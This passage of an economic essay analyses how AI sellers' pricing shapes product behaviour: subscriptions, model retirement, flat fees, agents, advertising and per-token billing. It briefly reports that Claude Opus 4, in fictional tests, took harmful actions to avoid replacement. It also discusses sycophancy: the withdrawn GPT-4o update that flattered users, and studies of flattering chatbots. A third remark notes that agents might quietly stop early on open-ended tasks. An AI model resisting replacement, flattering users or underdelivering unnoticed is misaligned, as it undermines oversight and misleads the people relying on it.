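The objection to subscriptions is that they weaken the seller's incentive to improve the product. A firm that sells upgrades has to persuade its customers to buy each new version, while a subscriber keeps paying until they cancel. Goettler and Gordon's simulations support this objection, because the chips that customers already owned pushed even a monopolist to make better ones. Subscribers have no old copy to keep using instead, so the seller doesn't face that pressure.

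Cohen argued the opposite in the McKinsey interview, saying that subscribers are "essentially deciding every month whether to renew". If so, Adobe would have to satisfy its customers more often than before. But the $69.99 price is for an annual plan paid in monthly instalments, so customers on that plan decide once a year.

Cancelling early could also be expensive. In March 2026, Adobe agreed to a proposed settlement with the American government over its subscription practices. The Justice Department's *Adobe Agrees to $150 Million Settlement and Injunction to Resolve Alleged Violations* describes allegations that Adobe hid a large early termination fee in fine print and behind inconspicuous links, and subjected customers who tried to cancel to unnecessary steps and delays. The proposed order would require Adobe to pay $75 million in penalties, provide $75 million in free services and make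 cancelling easy. In its statement on the settlement, Adobe (2026) said it had designed the subscription model "to accelerate innovation".

The allegations bear directly on that claim. A firm whose customers can leave easily has to keep its product good to keep their money. When leaving is hard, some customers will pay whether or not the product improves, so the firm gains less from each improvement. Rules that make cancelling easier may therefore improve software quality as well as save consumers money.

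Some subscribers don't want the improvements. Brecko (2016), in *New Features Free of Charge*, studied customer records from an unnamed Fortune 500 software firm that sold subscriptions of mostly 12 or 24 months. The firm released new versions each year and let subscribers upgrade for free, yet many renewed older versions. Brecko estimated how much different customers valued each version, accounting for the effort of installing and learning a new one. Most customers valued the new versions, but those who cared most about the product and least about its price preferred the previous version.

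Brecko labels the work preliminary, and one firm's customers may be unusual. Still, it suggests that the people who pay most readily are sometimes paying for the program to stay as it is and keep working. In those cases, a subscription seller has a stronger reason to invest in upkeep than in new features. That favors self-maintenance but gives less support to Choudhary's result.

The seller may still not let these customers keep the version they like, because old versions need their own security patches and have to work with new operating systems, sometimes with the help of people who still understand the old code. In Brecko's analysis, a firm that moves everyone to one continuously updated version loses some profit from its most valuable customers, but makes more profit overall if old versions cost enough to maintain. Brecko sees the same trade-off in Adobe's switch and in Microsoft's decision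 to offer Windows 10 free to users of Windows 7 and 8 until July 2016.

### Charging for maintenance separately

Firms that sell perpetual licences to businesses often also charge a yearly maintenance fee, which covers upgrades, technical help or both. Oracle has long charged about 22 per cent of the licence price a year, so a customer who stays for five years pays more for support than for the licence.

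Whether a firm that sells maintenance contracts gains from automating maintenance depends on whether it can keep charging for it. Suppose a customer buys a $1,000 licence and pays $220 a year for maintenance, which costs the seller $80 a year to provide. Over five years, the seller collects $1,100 in maintenance fees and spends $400. If it automates the work on its own side and keeps the fee, it saves up to $400. If it instead sells a program that maintains itself, the customer can drop the contract. The seller would then save the $400 but lose the $1,100 in fees, leaving it $700 worse off.

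The firm could try to recover the $700 by charging more for the licence, and customers who expected to save $1,100 should be willing to pay the extra. But as with the self-improving programs in the last section, they would have to believe before buying that the program will still be fixing itself years later. A yearly fee requires less trust, since a disappointed customer can stop paying.

The seller therefore has good reason to build software that it can maintain automatically, but much less reason to sell software that maintains itself. A seller could use coding agents on its own servers to read error reports, write patches and send them only to customers with a current contract. To those customers, the program would seem to maintain itself until the contract ended and the patches stopped.

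In 2014, Adobe billed consulting for time and materials but spread maintenance income over the length of each contract, according to its annual report. Together with training, these services brought in $443 million that year and cost $190 million to provide, mostly for staff. An agent that halved the hours needed for a maintenance contract would increase Adobe's profit. In consulting, the same agent would halve the hours Adobe could bill a client, reducing its revenue unless it raised its hourly rate or found more work.

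Sellers have automated a good deal of maintenance. In 2001 IBM began a programme called autonomic computing, named after the part of the nervous system that regulates heartbeat and breathing. The aim was to build computer systems that configure, repair, tune and protect themselves. IBM also had a large business managing other companies' computers. Automating this work would not reduce its income from fixed-price contracts, and IBM would keep whatever it saved on labour. Customers who needed fewer specialists to run a computer system might also buy more of IBM's machines and software.

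Oracle announced its Autonomous Database in 2017. It installs patches, makes backups and adjusts its own settings for speed, tasks that customers' own database administrators used to do. Oracle was automating work that mainly its customers had paid for, and it could charge them for the automation. It sells the product as a cloud service, so the automation ends when the customer stops paying. Two prominent examples can't establish a pattern, but in neither did the seller give up a maintenance fee to offer software that maintains itself.

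### Retiring hosted models

Companies that host AI models face the costs that Brecko describes, and deal with them by withdrawing old models. Customers who build a product on a model often choose a snapshot, a dated version that the seller promises not to change. Because a snapshot's weights don't wear out, it stops working only when the seller shuts it down.

OpenAI plans to shut down the GPT-5 snapshot dated 7 August 2025 on 11 December 2026, sixteen months later. It gave six months' notice, the minimum it promises for generally available models unless safety or legal compliance requires a faster schedule. Specialised versions get at least three months' notice, and previews may get as little as two weeks. However, OpenAI announced the end of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 only three months ahead.

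Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. The retirement history in its *Model deprecations* shows that it used to give much longer notice for some models, but it has given only 60 to 62 days for every retirement announced since December 2025. Anthropic also lists an earliest retirement date for each current model. For Claude Fable 5.2, that date is 9 November 2027, exactly a year after its release.

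| Model | Date in the model's name | Notice given | Shutdown | Length of notice | Age at shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 3 | 29 February 2024 | 30 June 2025 | 5 January 2026 | 6 months | 22 months |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 3 months | 21 months |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 5 June 2026 | 5 August 2026 | 2 months | 12 months |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 11 June 2026 | 11 December 2026 | 6 months | 16 months |
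| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 30 September 2026 | 30 November 2026 | 2 months | 14 months |

For comparison, Microsoft supported Windows 98 for eight years, and people could go on using it afterwards.

Calvano's reason for destroying old copies doesn't apply here, because customers own no copies of a hosted model. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* says the company retires old models because the cost and complexity of keeping models available grow roughly in proportion to the number it serves. This is plausible, because the chips that hold an old model ready for a few customers could be serving a new one to many. A seller might also want customers to move to a more expensive or more profitable model, but retirement dates alone can't show whether this is a motive.

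Whatever the motive, customers have to do the maintenance. Both companies warn that software built on their models may need occasional updates to keep working, and both advise customers to test the replacement before they switch. A customer whose models last a year must test and switch twice as often as one whose models last two. In October 2026, Anthropic also removed three parameters from the newest version of its programming interface, including temperature, which controls how varied a model's answers are. A program that still sends one of them to that version gets an error. When OpenAI retires a model, customers also lose any fine-tuned versions they have made from it.

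These losses affect the seller only to the extent that they lead customers to leave or spend less. In terms of the profit test, the seller saves the running cost C, while users bear much of the loss of value V. A seller can therefore profit from retiring a model even when keeping it for another year would be better overall.

Customers can sometimes keep using a model after its developer retires it. OpenAI may let developers pay for dedicated capacity to run a model past its shutdown date, so those who still want the model pay to keep it available. Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for the Claude models on their platforms, so a model may last longer there. When OpenAI stops serving its speech-recognition model whisper-1 in February 2027, customers will still be able to run Whisper themselves because OpenAI has published its weights. They will have something close to a perpetual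 licence, but they will have to maintain the model themselves.

Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. It has also promised to interview each model before retiring it, asking about its development and use, and to record any preferences it expresses. Among its reasons are that retiring models hurts users who value a particular one and limits research, and that models may have interests of their own. It also cites tests with fictional scenarios in which Claude Opus 4 took harmful actions to avoid replacement when it had no other options. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, welcomed the promises as "steps beyond anything I've seen at other AI labs".

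Stored weights are of little immediate use to a business that depends on a retired model, because the promise to keep the weights doesn't include a promise to run them. Anthropic has made one exception, Claude Opus 3, which it retired in January 2026 but kept available to paying users of its chat service and, on request, to developers. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* describes the model as beloved by many users and makes no commitment to do the same for other models. Anthropic would like to keep all its models available but says its capacity to do so is limited.

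A cheaper remedy is to make it easier for customers to switch models. OpenAI suggests that customers ask Codex, its coding agent, to update their projects for the replacement model. If agents can do this reliably each time a model is retired, short retirement schedules would do less damage. OpenAI gains too, since it can retire models with fewer complaints and sells the agent that does the work.

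## Flat monthly fees and advertising: which uses earn money and which lose it

The last section's argument for subscriptions works best for software that costs little to run. When a seller of AI models charges a flat monthly fee, each answer it provides after a customer has paid for the month adds to its costs but not its revenue.

### A $20 plan with two kinds of user

In any month, the firm's profit from one user is

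F − c × u,

where F is the fee, c is the cost of running the model per million tokens, and u is the number of tokens the user consumes, in millions. The firm earns this only while the user keeps renewing. If a share q of users cancel each month, they stay for 1/q months on average. Ignoring interest, a new user is then worth

(F − c × u)/q.

Take an invented plan that costs $20 a month, with running costs of $2 per million tokens. A light user who consumes 3 million tokens costs the firm $6 and leaves it $14. A user who runs agents all month consumes 100 million tokens, costs $200 and leaves the firm $180 worse off. If a share s of users run agents, the average profit per user is

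14 × (1 − s) − 180 × s = 14 − 194 × s,

which falls to zero when s is about 7 per cent. One agent user wipes out the profit from almost 13 light ones.

The best customer therefore stays for years and uses little, and staying matters more. If 5 per cent of light users cancel each month, each one brings in $280 over 20 months. Reducing cancellations to 4 per cent raises that to $350. To gain as much from lower use, the firm would have to cut a light user's consumption from 3 million tokens a month to 1.25 million. So the firm can gain even from a feature that adds a million tokens to each light user's month, if it brings cancellations below about 4.3 per cent.

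The firm loses $180 a month on each agent user for as long as they stay, and they have good reason to stay. If agent users stay twice as long as light users, the plan loses money once they make up just under 4 per cent of new customers.

An agent can lose the firm money and still be worth running, since a subscriber might be willing to pay $500 for a month of work that costs $200 to run. But when a light user who already subscribes starts running agents, revenue R stays the same while running cost C rises by $194, so agents fail the profit test. Flat fees also encourage waste, because a subscriber pays nothing extra to set an agent on a task that is worth 50 cents and costs the firm $5.

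The firm can limit use or move agents to a cheaper model. The table assumes that agent users consume everything the plan allows and that light users' costs don't change.

| | Cost of an agent user | Firm's profit on that user | Share of agent users at which the plan breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | $200 | −$180 | 7% |
| Limit of 30 million tokens | $60 | −$40 | 26% |
| Model with a seventh of the running cost, no limit | $29 | −$9 | 62% |
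| Limit of 10 million tokens | $20 | $0 | 100% |

The firm can also charge separately for heavy use. At $3 per million tokens beyond the first 10 million, an agent user whose usage stayed the same would pay an extra $270 and become the firm's most profitable customer. This changes what the firm wants from its agents, as the next section explains. A $200 plan would be a cruder alternative that would just cover the cost of serving this user.

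The firm can also choose not to offer always-on agents. Suppose 5 of every 100 users run them. The firm earns $430 a month from all 100 users if it offers agents, but $1,330 from the other 95 if it doesn't and those 5 leave. Withholding agents would earn the firm less only if more than 64 of those 95 also left for a rival.

A firm that offers agents for a flat monthly fee saves money when they finish a job with fewer tokens and loses money when they find more work to do. Some of the savings come from real efficiency, but the firm also saves when an agent stops a little early on an open-ended task, possibly without the customer noticing.

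### OpenClaw, Copilot and the return of the meter

Several sellers changed their terms in 2026, as one would expect from this arithmetic. Many people had connected their Claude subscriptions to OpenClaw, a free, open-source program for running AI agents continuously. On 4 April, Anthropic stopped letting subscriptions cover this use, so people had to pay by the token to keep using OpenClaw with Claude. Boris Cherny, head of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, explained that the company had not designed its subscriptions for the way such tools use Claude, according to Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed*.

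Estimates of the gap between what these users paid and what they consumed vary widely. The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026) puts a full day's work by one OpenClaw agent at $1,000 to $5,000, and cites analysts who found that heavy users would pay over five times as much at the prices Anthropic charges developers. Zed (2026), a code editor company whose customers stood to lose from Anthropic's changes, put the multiple at 15 to 30. All these figures use Anthropic's selling prices, and its running costs may be much lower. Anthropic would break even on users who consumed five times what they paid if running a model cost it a fifth of what it charges developers, but it would almost certainly lose money on those who consumed 30 times what they paid.

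Anthropic has revised the terms repeatedly since then. In May it announced that subscriptions would again cover outside tools, but only through a separate monthly credit of $20 to $200, depending on the plan, spent at developer prices. The credit was due to start on 15 June and would also have applied to the Agent SDK, Anthropic's kit for building agents. Anthropic paused the change that day, and *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* states that the kit and third-party apps still draw on ordinary subscription limits. The pause may not have applied to every tool. In July the blog Invidious Musings described signing in to an outside coding agent with a Claude subscription and still being charged by the token.

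Since 7 October the larger plans have also included monthly credits for developer use. Under Anthropic's *Legal and compliance* terms, the advertised limits assume "ordinary, individual usage", and outside developers may not route their customers' requests through subscriptions. Subscribers can therefore run an agent they built themselves within the plan's limits, but a company that sells an agent built on Claude must pay by the token.

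GitHub, the code-hosting company owned by Microsoft, used to measure customers' use of its coding assistant, Copilot, by counting requests, so a quick question and an autonomous coding session lasting hours could cost a customer the same. GitHub (2026) called this "no longer sustainable" and said it had absorbed much of the rising cost. From 1 June, it replaced requests with credits that customers use up according to the tokens they consume. The $10 plan stayed at the same price and comes with $10 of credits. Simple code completions remain unlimited. GitHub also promised to loosen its usage limits once the new billing was in place, which makes sense if both are ways to control the cost of heavy use.

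Microsoft has made a narrower change to its office assistant, also called Copilot. Since 1 December, new Copilot Business licences bought through resellers have come with metering switched on, according to Frontier's *Microsoft Makes Metered AI Default-On for New CSP Copilot Business Sales* (2026). Existing licences are unchanged. The fixed price still covers drafting and summarising, but long-running agents use credits. Each user can spend up to 4,000 credits a month unless the customer changes the cap. Frontier adds that the seat fee in Anthropic's current Enterprise plan covers only access, and all use is billed at developer prices.

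In both versions of Copilot, the seller kept a flat fee for short tasks that cost little to run and charged for agents by usage. These firms still built agents, but the flat fee kept them from including unlimited agent work in the price.

### Cost control, or favouring Anthropic's own tools?

Critics of the OpenClaw decision suspected another motive, because Claude Code stayed in the subscription and OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, had joined OpenAI in February. Steinberger accused Anthropic of copying popular features into its own closed product and then locking out open source. He now works for a competitor, but his complaint deserves an answer. Claude subscriptions already had usage limits, so it is unclear why it mattered which program sent the requests.

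A firm can set its usage limits above the break-even point as long as few people reach them. In the invented example, a plan with a 30-million-token limit makes money until a quarter of its users hit the limit every month. A program like OpenClaw can use up its owner's limit every month because it can run all night, while a person typing has to stop to eat and sleep.

Anthropic's own tools may also cost it less than outside tools for the same work. VentureBeat's *Anthropic reinstates OpenClaw and third-party agent usage on Claude subscriptions* reports that they reuse text the model has already processed, and Cherny said that outside tools often bypassed this cache. In the 100-step job described earlier, the bill at Anthropic's prices was $6 with caching and $84 without.

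But a firm that cared only about cost could have counted uncached tokens more heavily against the limit, or allowed any outside tool that used the cache well. Anthropic instead treated tools differently mostly based on who made them. Under the May plan, running Claude Code in a terminal window inside Zed would have counted against a user's ordinary limits, while running it through Zed's own interface would have used the separate credit. Caching alone can hardly explain that difference, although requests are easier to automate through such an interface, which could lead to heavier use.

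Cost probably explains why Anthropic acted, and competition may help explain where it set the boundary. The two motives are hard to separate because whoever designs an agent decides how many tokens a job takes, so a firm that charges a flat fee has good reason to want customers to use its own agents.

### Dots: an always-on agent for $20 a month

OpenAI seems to have gone against the calculation. Its Dots are personal assistants that keep working between conversations, each on its own cloud computer. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a Dot that notices a recently bought television has become $300 cheaper and, with the owner's approval, starts a refund request. Dots launched in September on plans costing $100 a month or more. On 2 December, OpenAI added them to the $20-a-month ChatGPT Plus plan at no extra charge.

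A month earlier this had looked difficult. Adam Fry, who runs ChatGPT's consumer business, called Dots "on the compute heavy side" and said that bringing them to most people would take a breakthrough in efficiency (Forlini, 2026, *Musk says Grok Bot's costs are 'unsustainably high'*). Grok Bot, a rival assistant from SpaceX, had 800,000 paid weekly users (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Grok Bot is growing fast*). Elon Musk complained that its costs were high relative to its revenue and suggested that SpaceX was cutting the assistant's computing allocation, so users reached their limits sooner.

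OpenAI says it has made a breakthrough in lowering the cost of agents. According to *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026), the company now sends many of a Dot's tasks to smaller models, and it says its new GPT-6.2 Sol costs about a seventh as much as GPT-6 Astra on harder everyday tasks. In the invented example, a saving of that size cuts the loss on an agent user from $180 to $9. But OpenAI measured the saving on its own set of tasks, such as booking classes and ordering groceries, which may differ from what a Dot does in practice. People may also use agents more as they become cheaper to run. If the agent user in the example consumed seven times as many tokens, the whole saving would disappear.

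Besides relying on efficiency, OpenAI limits how much work Dots on Plus can do each day. It has raised this limit temporarily and may lower it again, according to Thesis9's *Does ChatGPT Plus Have a Dot Now?* (2026). At the limit, the owner can still chat with the Dot, but it can't start new tasks in other threads until the next reset. Work that the Dot passes to Codex counts against the owner's Codex allowance. Enterprise customers pay nothing extra for Dots until billing starts on 14 January 2027.

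OpenAI is moving towards metering the rest of the plan too. From December, Plus subscribers have one allowance for ChatGPT and Codex, measured in tokens. Quick "instant" chat doesn't count towards it. Subscribers who run out can wait, upgrade or buy credits, according to OpenAI's *Understanding ChatGPT and Codex usage limits*. OpenAI expects most users won't have to wait more often than before. Some soon ran short, including one who used a quarter of a five-hour allowance in seven minutes, as TechRadar's *‘I’m already down 25% in seven minutes!’* reported on 1 December.

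Dots show that a cheap flat-fee plan can include limited always-on agents, but not that such agents are profitable, with or without limits. OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in cash this year, by Forlini's account, and may be accepting losses to win users from Meta's rival assistant Muse.

Customers also limit how far a seller can cut back. In October, OpenAI planned to lower the usage allowance on its $200 plan without lowering the price. After complaints, it dropped the idea and announced it was doubling limits on the plans that cost more than Plus, as McNeal (2026) reported in *OpenAI caves to backlash and reverses course on reducing ChatGPT usage limits*. Subscribers on those plans pay five to 25 times as much as Plus users, so OpenAI has more to lose if they leave. In August, it had restored a limit on Plus use in any five-hour period but left the more expensive plans unchanged, according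 to Gangwar (2026) in *Bad news*.

### Advertising pays for attention

A free user brings in no fee, so without advertising every message is a loss. If the firm earns an amount a each time it shows an ad, and a user sees n ads in a month, its profit on that user becomes

a × n − c × u.

More use can now increase profit, provided that it brings enough ads with it.

OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT on 9 February 2026 to American users of the free version and the $8-a-month Go plan. The ads are labeled and appear below the answers. Advertisers paid $60 per thousand views at first, but within ten weeks some were paying $25, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT ads just went cost-per-click*. OpenAI projected $2.5 billion in advertising revenue for 2026 and $100 billion for 2030.

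At $25 per thousand views, one ad brings in 2.5 cents, which pays for 12,500 tokens at the invented running cost of $2 per million. A short exchange of 2,000 tokens costs 0.4 cents, so the firm makes money even if only one exchange in six carries an ad. An agent task that uses a million tokens costs $2, and the firm would have to show 80 ads to cover it. But the user is doing something else while the agent works, so nobody would see the ads.

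Advertising of this kind therefore earns more from frequent, short conversations and little from long autonomous work. This is consistent with the exclusion of Dots from the free and Go plans, which carry the ads, although the cost of Dots would be enough to explain it. Payment for completed purchases could make autonomous work more profitable, since a firm might earn a fee when its agent books a hotel, even if the user sees few ads. The Next Web reports that OpenAI is exploring formats designed to produce purchases within a conversation.

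*ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins* (Goldman, 2026) reports OpenAI's promise that ads will not influence ChatGPT's answers, which the company says it optimises for helpfulness. OpenAI also says it does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT. Those promises address the most obvious dangers, but OpenAI said in August 2025 that it does look at whether people return each day, week or month, as a sign that they find ChatGPT useful. Return visits are a reasonable measure of usefulness, but they also support advertising and subscription revenue, and they don't show whether a user came back for good advice or for praise.

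Anthropic has ruled out advertising in Claude, though it leaves itself room to reconsider. Its *Claude is a space to think* gives the example of someone who mentions trouble sleeping. An assistant without ads would explore the possible causes, while one funded by ads would also have a reason to look for something to sell. Anthropic argues that even ads kept separate from the answers would create an incentive to get people to spend more time with Claude and return more often, though the most useful conversation may be short. It concedes that ads users choose to see might avoid some of these problems.

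The argument about incentives is sound but limited, and Anthropic overstates it by claiming that Claude's "only incentive is to give a helpful answer". Anthropic sells subscriptions, so it gains when people renew for any reason. It also gained from refusing to run ads. The Next Web credits Anthropic's television commercials attacking ads in AI with an 11 per cent rise in daily users. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that Anthropic sells an expensive product to rich people while OpenAI has to reach billions who can't pay. He has a point, because ads give a firm a reason to offer free users something better than the cheapest model they will accept.

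### Flattery and the reasons people stay

Flat fees and advertising both reward a firm for making its assistant pleasant to return to. A long chat costs the firm money if it charges a flat fee, but can bring in more revenue if it sells advertising. Under either model, the firm can keep users by having the assistant remember their preferences, which a later section covers, and perhaps also by having it agree with what they say.

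OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had limited flattery. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because its scores on standard tests looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like it. ChatGPT carried no ads at the time, so advertising can't have caused the flattery.

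Experiments confirm that people often like being flattered. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee, Khadpe and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 leading models and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than human respondents did. Two experiments with 1,604 participants in total then compared flattering and non-flattering AI responses to personal conflicts. In one, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a model. Flattery left people more convinced they were right and less willing to make up. They also rated the flattering responses as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

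In *Sycophantic AI Increases Attitude Extremity and Overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye, Globig and colleagues (2025) found a similar preference in three experiments with 3,285 people, who discussed political topics with chatbots that either validated or challenged their views. Participants preferred the agreeable chatbots and regarded them as unbiased. Brief conversations with these chatbots made people's opinions more extreme.

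Flattery can backfire when the user needs a correct answer. In *Flattering to Deceive* (2024), Carro had one group answer factual questions using a deliberately flattering version of ChatGPT and another group using the standard one. When participants could choose whether to keep using the assistant, those with the flattering version relied on it less and reported trusting it less. A firm may therefore lose customers by flattering them if they can check the assistant's work, as programmers often can. None of these experiments measured whether anyone renewed a subscription. If flattery did reduce monthly cancellations from 5 to 4 per cent, it would be worth $70 per light user in the invented example, and the firm would be strongly tempted to use it.

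It is harder to show that revenue causes the flattery. Sharma, Tong, Korbak and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found that people, and the automated graders developers train on people's choices, sometimes prefer a well-written flattering answer to a correct one. Training a model on such ratings would produce some flattery even if the developer had no customers. The 11 models Cheng and colleagues tested included open-weight ones, which anyone can run without paying the developer a subscription.

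Revenue could still matter by influencing which training methods a firm keeps and which versions it releases. Testing this would require keeping the training method the same while changing the source of revenue. A firm could train two versions from the same model with the same ratings, then have one team choose between candidate releases by renewals or ad views and another by whether they solved users' problems. If the first team consistently chose more flattering versions, revenue would be the cause. If both teams chose equally flattering versions, the training method would be the more likely explanation.

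Outsiders could look for weaker evidence by studying the spread of advertising. OpenAI extended ads from the United States to Canada, Australia and New Zealand in April 2026, so researchers could send the same questions from countries with and without ads, before and after each launch. If flattery rose only where ads had arrived, that would suggest revenue was the cause. If it did not change, that would prove little, because OpenAI may serve the same model everywhere. Internal release records would be more informative, especially if they showed that staff warned a version was too flattering and managers released it because it kept more subscribers. The GPT-4o records that OpenAI has described are similar in that testers had doubts about the model while users approved of it. But OpenAI mentions no revenue forecast in its account, and it withdrew the model within days of the complaints.

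## Charging by the token: when longer work pays

In the last section's example, charging $3 per million tokens beyond a monthly allowance turned the always-on agent user from the firm's least profitable customer into its most profitable. A seller that charges by the token earns its price minus its running cost on every extra token, so it has no reason to make an agent stop early and may have an incentive to let it keep running. The strength of that incentive depends mainly on whether customers know what a finished job costs and can take the job to another seller.

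### What the meter counts

Sellers charge more for the tokens a model writes (output) than for those it reads (input), and least for cached input. Most leading models also write reasoning tokens, in which they work through a problem before answering, and customers pay for these even if they never see them. *Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's older o1 and o3 models, which return only a short summary of their reasoning, though customers pay for all of it.

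Anthropic and OpenAI charge the same for their newest top models, except for cached input:

| Price per million tokens | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Input | $8 | $8 |
| Cached input | $0.20 | $0.40 |
| Output | $40 | $40 |
| Cost of a 100-step job | $6 | $8 |

The last row is the job from the first section, in which an agent rereads 10 million cached tokens and writes 100,000. OpenAI's prices come from TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra*, which also reports that the input price doubles and the output price rises by 50% for requests with more than 272,000 input tokens. Customers who can wait for a batch job pay half the standard price, and those who want faster answers pay at least double. Amazon and Microsoft resell the model at OpenAI's prices, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed* (2026).

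An agent rereads its record at every step, so its bill grows with the square of the session's length, as Oz points out in *How to Cut Claude Token Costs*. If each step adds 2,000 tokens to the record, an agent reads about 10 million tokens over 100 steps and 40 million over 200. A seller that charges by the token therefore earns more from one long job than from two jobs half as long.

*Analytic next-to-leading-order helicity cross sections for vector-boson production at finite transverse momentum* (2026) reports the token use of a two-month physics calculation done with AI agents. The models read billions of tokens and wrote millions. The physicists worked under a subscription, but at list prices the tokens would have cost an amount comparable to the $6,000 to $20,000 they estimated for the computer time to check the results.

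### A fixed fee plus a price per token

Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin (2025), in *The Economics of Large Language Models*, work out which prices would earn a monopolist the most. In their model, a customer has many tasks and decides how many tokens to spend on each. More tokens give a more accurate result, but each one adds less than the one before. In their main example, the accuracy of a task that uses x input tokens and y output tokens is

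x^α × y^β × (b + z)^γ,

where b is the quality of the basic model, z is the number of tokens the customer spends on fine-tuning it, and the exponents α, β and γ add up to less than one. Only customers with enough valuable work pay for fine-tuning, which a later section covers. If α and β are both ¼, doubling the input and output raises accuracy by about 41 per cent.

A customer's gain from each task is the accuracy on that task times the value of getting it right. Customers know these values, but the seller doesn't. Bergemann and colleagues show that one number per customer, θ, is enough, so the seller doesn't need a separate guess about every task. θ combines how much a customer's tasks are worth with how many there are. With the exponents above, a customer with 100 tasks worth $10 each has the same θ as one with 25 tasks worth $20 each, and both buy the same number of tokens.

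If a seller charged everyone the same price per token, a high price would discourage use and a low one would let the heaviest users pay far less than they would be willing to. A fixed fee collects money from heavy users without discouraging use, but a fee set high enough for them would drive lighter users away. The seller does best with a menu of two-part tariffs, which are plans that combine a fixed fee with a price per token. The plan with the low fee has a high price per token, which deters heavy users because they use so many tokens.

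The price per token on each plan is the seller's cost times θ/φ(θ), where

φ(θ) = θ − (1 − F(θ))/f(θ).

F(θ) is the share of customers with a lower θ and f(θ) measures how common that θ is. The subtracted term reflects what the seller gives up on keener customers, who could switch to any plan it makes more attractive. In the worked example, θ runs from 0 to 1 and the price is 2θ/(3θ − 1) times cost. If a million tokens cost the seller $2, the menu includes these plans:

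| Customer's θ | Fixed fee | Price per million tokens | Tokens bought | Tokens the customer would buy at cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $100 | $4.00 | 38 million | 150 million |
| 0.67 | $200 | $2.67 | 150 million | 474 million |
| 1 | $850 | $2.00 | 2,400 million | 2,400 million |

The keenest customer comes out $1,700 ahead on the $850 plan and would be only $500 ahead on the $100 plan, so it chooses the $850 plan, as the seller intended. The seller turns away the 56 per cent of customers whose θ is below a third, although many of them would pay more for a few tokens than those tokens cost to supply.

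In this example, the price of tokens falls from twice their cost to cost as use rises, and the seller makes its money on heavy users through the fee, although the abstract describes "higher markups for more intensive users". The seller would therefore gain nothing by padding the work of its largest customer, but it gains $2 per million tokens from the customer in the first row, who already buys too few.

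Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin reach a similar result in a different form in *Menu Pricing of Large Language Models* (2025, revised March 2026). The customer commits to a budget and spends it on different kinds of token, each priced at what it costs the seller. Bergemann and Wang's *Optimal Pricing of Cloud Services* (2025) studies such commitments in cloud computing, where customers sign before they know how much they will need.

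The March revision also adds competition from open-source models and finds that it changes both which customers buy and how much computing they get. The numbers above suggest why. The customer in the first row gains only $50 from its plan. It would gain $75 by buying tokens for an open-weight model at $2 per million with no fixed fee, even if that model were half as accurate for the same number of tokens. The keenest customer would gain only $300 from the open model, so it keeps its plan. The monopolist therefore loses its lighter users to open models first, unless it cuts its prices to keep them.

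The public price lists of OpenAI and Anthropic have no fixed fee, so they don't match the best menu. Large customers negotiate contracts with secret terms, which Bergemann and colleagues expect to include volume discounts. If they are right, the customers who run the most agents bring in the smallest margin per token.

### When a briefer model sells more tokens

In this model, customers decide how many tokens to spend. In practice, much of their token use depends on how the seller trained the agent. One agent may need a million tokens for a job that a better-trained one finishes in 700,000. A short calculation shows when the seller gains from the better-trained agent.

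Let L be the number of tokens a task takes and p the price per token, so a task costs p × L. Suppose that whenever the price of a task rises by 1 per cent, customers order e per cent fewer tasks. Economists call e the elasticity of demand. If e is constant, the number of tasks is

A × (p × L)^(−e),

where A is the size of the market. Multiplying by L gives the number of tokens sold:

A × p^(−e) × L^(1 − e).

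If the price per token stays the same, token sales vary as L to the power 1 − e. Profit from running the model varies in the same way, since the seller earns the same margin on every token. Cutting the length of every task by 30 per cent has these effects:

| Elasticity e | Tasks ordered | Tokens sold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no change | −30% |
| 0.5 | +20% | −16% |
| 1 | +43% | no change |
| 2 | +104% | +43% |

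Shorter output earns the seller more money if elasticity is above 1 and less if it is below 1. The extra earnings also have to cover the cost of development. In the first section's example, a $4 million improvement halves the length of a report. A seller charging by the token would recover that cost in the first year only if elasticity were above about 1.26.

The same calculation applies to maintenance and memory. Suppose a company pays by the token for an agent that maintains its billing program. One thorough repair takes 10 million tokens and prevents ten later repairs of 3 million each. The customer wants the thorough repair, but the seller then sells 10 million tokens instead of 30 million. An agent that remembers how the program works also uses fewer tokens, because it doesn't have to reread the code. A seller that charges by the token therefore earns more when maintenance is continuous,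 unless customers whose software needs little maintenance respond by bringing it much more work.

Competition raises e, the elasticity each seller faces. A seller whose model alone becomes briefer takes work from its rivals, as well as gaining any extra work that customers now find worth ordering. If every seller's model became briefer at once, only the extra work would remain. In a textbook model where firms sell identical products and each takes its rivals' output as fixed, each of n equal firms faces n times the elasticity of the whole market. With a market elasticity of 0.5, a monopolist that cut length by 30 per cent at an unchanged price per token would sell 16 per cent fewer tokens, while one of four equal firms that made the cut alone would sell 43 per cent more. Once its three rivals made the same cut, all four would be selling 16 per cent fewer tokens than at the start.

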